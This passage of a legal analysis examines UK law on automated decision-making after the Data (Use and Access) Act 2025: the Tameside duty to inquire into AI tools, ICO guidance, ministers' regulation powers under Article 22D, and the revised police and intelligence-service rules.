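People affected by a public body's decision may have another way to challenge it when Article 22C does not apply. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, published on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog on 2 December, Huq (2026) argues that officials who rely on AI recommendations have a common law duty to inquire. Courts can enforce that duty through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

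The duty comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools and abandon an approved plan for comprehensives. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the plan. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers' help.

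Huq applies the same reasoning to software. If an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, a reasonable official should look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far the inquiries must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

The duty is not easy to enforce. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about Richard III's remains, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate because, once an official relies substantially on a system, the system's reliability may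 become central to whether the decision is rational. Huq's approach would be easier for courts to adopt because it keeps the existing threshold for intervening. Claimants would still have to show that the authority's inquiries were irrational, and they may struggle to do so if they don't know that officials used AI.

Lawyers have made a similar argument about asylum claims. The campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion from the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson on two Home Office tools, one that summarises asylum interviews and one that summarises information about applicants' countries of origin. Cloisters' *Legal opinion finds Home Office use of AI in asylum decision making* reports their conclusion that aspects of the current use are likely to be unlawful, including the failure to tell applicants about it. According to the immigration law site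 EIN, they also think the Home Office could breach the *Tameside* duty if it does not properly assess the tools' accuracy, their risk of bias and whether alternatives without AI would save as much time, though a court might disagree with the barristers' opinion.

The asylum tools show why the duty to inquire could matter. The ICO says in its draft guidance that using generative AI to summarise a meeting will usually fall outside the rules on automated decisions. Omissions from an asylum interview summary can do far more harm, but Article 22C does not apply as long as a caseworker genuinely decides the claim. The duty could fill part of that gap for public bodies, but it does not help the warehouse applicant because a private retailer does not owe it.

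### The guidance and the code still to come

The ICO's interpretation is not yet final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) said that the previous guidance would be withdrawn only after the ICO had consulted on the draft and finalised it. The final version was due in summer 2026, but the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. Since February, controllers have therefore been applying the new articles using a draft and older guidance on a rule that no longer exists.

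Statutory instrument 2026/425 requires the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which will probably follow in 2027. Rijo points out that the code will carry more weight than guidance because the ICO will take it into account in enforcement. The ICO intends to draw on the draft guidance and on evidence about AI agents, which can make bookings, buy things or share data on someone's behalf. It collected that evidence between 8 October and 20 November 2026, with automated decision-making as one of six themes.

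## Ministers' powers, the police and the intelligence services

Ministers can override the ICO's view of when a human is meaningfully involved. Article 22D lets the secretary of state decide by regulation which decisions the new rules cover and add detail to the safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also rewrote the separate rules for the police and changed the test for the intelligence services.

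### What ministers can decide by regulation

Under Article 22D(1), ministers can make regulations declaring that decisions of a certain kind do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. If the retailer's manager only glances at low-scoring applications before rejecting them, the ICO would treat the rejections as solely automated. But if ministers declared that a human is meaningfully involved whenever a trained manager sees the score and confirms the result, the manager could carry on as before, and the rejected applicants would lose the safeguards in Article 22C and the limits on the use of special category data. Ministers could also declare that a manager who has not opened an application is not meaningfully involved, in which case the applicants would keep these protections.

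Article 22D(2) also lets ministers specify which decisions count as having a "similarly significant" effect. The Public Law Project warned that ministers could use this power to exclude interim decisions, such as the automatic suspension of someone's Universal Credit because software predicts fraud. The charity's 2023 evidence cites the MP Kate Osamor, who told Parliament that 29 Bulgarian nationals in her constituency had lost their payments during fraud investigations. One constituent received no benefits for 11 months.

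But this power does not cover decisions with a legal effect, and stopping a statutory benefit probably has one. People refused a loan or a job are more exposed to it, because those refusals usually count as significant only through their practical effect.

Ministers can also add safeguards, set detailed requirements for the existing four, or rule that a particular measure is not enough. For example, they could require written explanations or rule that a general privacy notice does not count as information about a decision. They may not amend Article 22C, so they cannot abolish the right to contest a decision.

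Ministers might still be able to make the right to contest a decision harder to use. In its memorandum on the bill's delegated powers, published by UK Parliament, the government suggested that people might reasonably have to contest some decisions more quickly where controllers need to act fast. A seven-day limit for job applicants, for example, would not change Article 22C's wording. A court might find that such a short limit did more than supplement the right, but Article 22D does not expressly forbid regulations that reduce protection.

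### How the powers changed between the bills

The Conservative bill would have given ministers more freedom. They could have used regulations to rewrite the definitions in Article 22A and to add to or vary the safeguards in Article 22C. In a memorandum published by UK Parliament, the government said this could not weaken protection, because ministers could not remove a safeguard that Parliament had put in the article.

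In May 2023, the Public Law Project asked for ministers' power to be limited to adding safeguards. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee took a similar view in its *10th Report of Session 2023–24* (2024). It noted that ministers could "vary" a safeguard by confining it to a limited range of decisions or circumstances. The committee recommended an explicit condition that regulations must not reduce the protection in Article 22C, and the same condition for the police.

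As introduced in October 2024, Labour's bill dropped the power to vary safeguards and barred regulations about safeguards from amending Article 22C. The Act kept both terms. The Public Law Project credited Labour with implementing some of the committee's recommendations. This change appears to be one of them, although a ban on amending the article is weaker than a ban on reducing protection.

Labour also removed the express power to rewrite Article 22A. That made less difference, because ministers don't need to change the article's text to declare that a human was meaningfully involved.

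Ministers have less freedom over safeguards than the Conservatives proposed, and in one respect less than under the old law, because section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 let them amend the safeguards for decisions that the law required or authorised. The more serious objection is to their powers over what counts as human involvement and what counts as significant, which determine whether people get any safeguards at all. The Lords committee did not criticise those powers in its 2024 report.

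### Flexibility and parliamentary control

The government argued that automated decision-making was developing too quickly, and in too many settings, for Parliament to address every doubtful case in an Act. It said ministers could use regulations to respond to new evidence and clarify the law for organisations. Its main example was profiling, because a profile's effect on a decision can range from almost decisive to minimal.

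The government has a reasonable point about uncertainty. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit score from an outside company could amount to a solely automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. A lender might need a court ruling to know whether its reliance was heavy enough to count. Regulations could settle this sooner and for a whole industry.

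Big Brother Watch objected that ministers should not control the interpretation of rights that Parliament has enacted. In 2023 it had called the original proposals some of the most extraordinary "Henry VIII powers" (powers that let ministers amend Acts by regulation) it had ever seen. Its *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill for Committee Stage* (2025) argued that the revised version still breached the separation of powers, because impartial interpretation belongs to the courts. This argument goes a little far, since regulations covering a whole class of future decisions are closer to legislation than to a judgment in one person's case. It is more worrying that a minister could remove protection from such a class with so little parliamentary control.

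Regulations under Article 22D follow the affirmative procedure, so both Houses must approve them but cannot normally amend them. According to Big Brother Watch, MPs last rejected an instrument under this procedure in 1978, in a vote on the dock labour scheme. The group was discussing the power to add recognised legitimate interests, which follows the same procedure.

Ministers can withhold regulations they expect to be voted down, so the record does not prove that MPs would accept any regulations put to them. Governments with a majority also usually win votes on bills. But MPs and peers can propose changes to individual clauses of a bill, while they can only accept or reject regulations as a whole. Ministers must consult the Information Commissioner before making regulations, but they do not need the commissioner's agreement.

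In the Lords debate of March 2024, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones said that the government's promise to maintain high standards was no guarantee against major changes by regulation. The Public Law Project wanted to remove ministers' power to define which decisions count as significant, and to set a minimum standard for human involvement. Reviewers would have needed the competence, training and authority to change a decision, and enough analytical understanding of the data. Baroness Jones had proposed the same minimum in opposition. It is hard to see why her own government left it out, since ministers could still have added detail for particular industries, which would have met much of the government's case for flexibility.

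Open Rights Group's *BRIEFING Data Use and Access Bill Henry VIII Powers* (2025) argued that the bill's powers were either unnecessary, because ministers would never use them, or certain to make the UK lose its EU adequacy decision. That argument leaves out modest uses, such as setting a deadline for explanations, which would be unlikely to concern the EU.

The official text of section 80 listed no later amendments in May 2026. Ministers may still have used Article 22D, because regulations can classify decisions without amending the Act. The 2026 instrument on the ICO's code of practice does not itself specify which decisions have meaningful human involvement.

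### What the police may now automate

Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 apply when police forces and other authorities process personal data for law enforcement. They have replaced sections 49 and 50.

| | Old sections 49 and 50 | New sections 50A to 50D |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that count | Adverse legal effects and other significant effects | Adverse legal effects and similarly significant adverse effects |
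| Solely automated decisions using ordinary data | Lawful only if the law required or authorised the decision | No specific legal authority needed |
| Solely automated decisions using sensitive data | Lawful only if the law required or authorised the decision | Lawful with explicit consent to all the processing behind the decision, or if the law requires or authorises the decision |
| Rights of the person affected | Notification, and a right to request reconsideration or a new decision that is not solely automated | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest, unless an exemption applies |

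The first change is small, because the old rules already covered legal effects only if they were adverse. The main change is that a police force making an automated decision with ordinary data no longer has to identify a law that requires or authorises it, though the force must still comply with the rest of data protection law.

Big Brother Watch also doubted that requiring legal authority would do much to restrain police use of sensitive data. It expected forces to rely on the common law and a patchwork of older legislation, as it said more than seven had done for live facial recognition. The concern is fair, but the old section 49 used the same test, so forces could have made the same argument under it.

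The group also complained that the police rules omit Article 22B's requirement of substantial public interest and its ban on relying on recognised legitimate interests. The missing public interest requirement matters more, because recognised legitimate interests are a ground for processing under the UK GDPR, whereas law enforcement processing has its own rules.

Ministers have broadly the same powers over police decisions as under Article 22D. Section 50D also lets them rewrite the definitions in section 50A itself, so it remains a Henry VIII power. The government said this would keep the full definition in one place for readers. Ministers can no longer use section 50D to vary the police safeguards, which addresses part of the Lords committee's criticism.

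Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool shows why the definition of human involvement matters in policing. Custody officers used it to help decide who could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. Of its 34 predictors, 29 were about past offending, and the others included age, gender and part of the person's postcode. Only people it rated as moderate risk were eligible. The Public Law Project warned that postcodes could create a feedback loop, in which police sent to high-risk areas make more arrests there, which then makes those areas look riskier.

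Whether the new rules would cover such a tool depends on how far officers could depart from its rating. If they always followed it, the decisions would probably be solely automated. Ministers could still declare that a custody officer's role was enough human involvement, and the safeguards would then no longer apply.

### Decisions the police can keep secret

Section 50C lets a police force withhold all four safeguards for a solely automated decision if this is necessary to avoid obstructing an inquiry or legal procedure, to avoid prejudicing the fight against crime or the execution of criminal penalties, or to protect public security, national security, or other people's rights and freedoms. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

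Suppose a police force's software analyses payment records and automatically selects someone for an intrusive investigation, with effects serious enough for the rules to apply. Telling the suspect could give them time to destroy evidence. The force could choose not to tell them, provided an officer properly reconsidered the selection soon afterwards.

The government's main reason for the exemption was that police rarely used automated decisions because they had to inform people about them. Its human rights memorandum, which Big Brother Watch quotes, said this duty could "tip off people that they are subject to investigation".

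Big Brother Watch accused ministers of permitting secret automated decisions. It argued that public bodies tend to overuse broad exemptions, citing its research on the welfare system. It also argued that section 50C does not specify what must happen if the officer finds a mistake. The section also sets no fixed deadline for the review and does not expressly require the force to tell the person once the risk has passed.

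The exemption offers more than the ordinary safeguards in one respect, because the review is compulsory even if nobody complains. But the officer reviews the decision without hearing from the person affected, who may be the only one who can point out that the software has confused two people with the same name. The government's argument is much stronger for delaying notification during a live investigation than for never notifying someone the police have cleared.

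The Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix shows the harm secrecy can do, although it was an intelligence database and the Public Law Project discussed it in relation to people's right to see their data. In 2018 the ICO found serious breaches of data protection law. Some people were on the database only because they had been victims of gang crime, and they could find out they were listed only by formally requesting their data. In a settlement with Liberty, the force admitted breaching people's right to privacy and agreed to let them apply to learn whether they were on the database.

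The Public Law Project did not discuss the police or intelligence rules in its 2025 evidence on the bill, but it signed the joint letter on policing that April.

### The intelligence services' looser test

Section 96 of the Data Protection Act 2018 still generally restricts automated decisions by the intelligence services, but it now covers fewer decisions. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to "accept, reject or influence the decision". The same definition applies to section 97, which gives people a right to intervene in automated decisions.

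The opportunity to intervene is enough, even if nobody uses it. If software flags a job applicant as a security risk and an analyst could have overruled it but never opened the file, the decision falls outside both sections. The same failure to open the file would normally make a retailer's or a police force's decision solely automated.

Big Brother Watch used a similar example of automated vetting and compared the new test unfavourably with a cookie banner, which at least requires a click. The comparison is fair because the wording does not require the analyst to do anything.

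The group made a weaker argument when it said the bill removed the rule that a decision with legal effects counts as significant. Section 80 deletes that rule from section 97 but extends the matching rule in section 96 to cover both sections.

In 2017 the Home Office minister Baroness Williams explained that the intelligence services might use automated processing as triage, to narrow an inquiry before searching their systems further. Requiring an analyst to consider every record at that stage could defeat the purpose. Big Brother Watch replied that a person should assess necessity and proportionality at exactly the point when the services decide whom to put under further surveillance. Exempting only the early sorting would have partly met both concerns, but the Act applies the looser test to every decision, including one that loses someone a job.

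Some police work could come under this test too. Labour's bill provided for designation notices, which let specified police forces and other authorities follow the intelligence services' data protection rules when processing data jointly with those services to safeguard national security. The government said a single set of rules would make joint operations easier. For that work, a force would need only to give an officer the chance to intervene.
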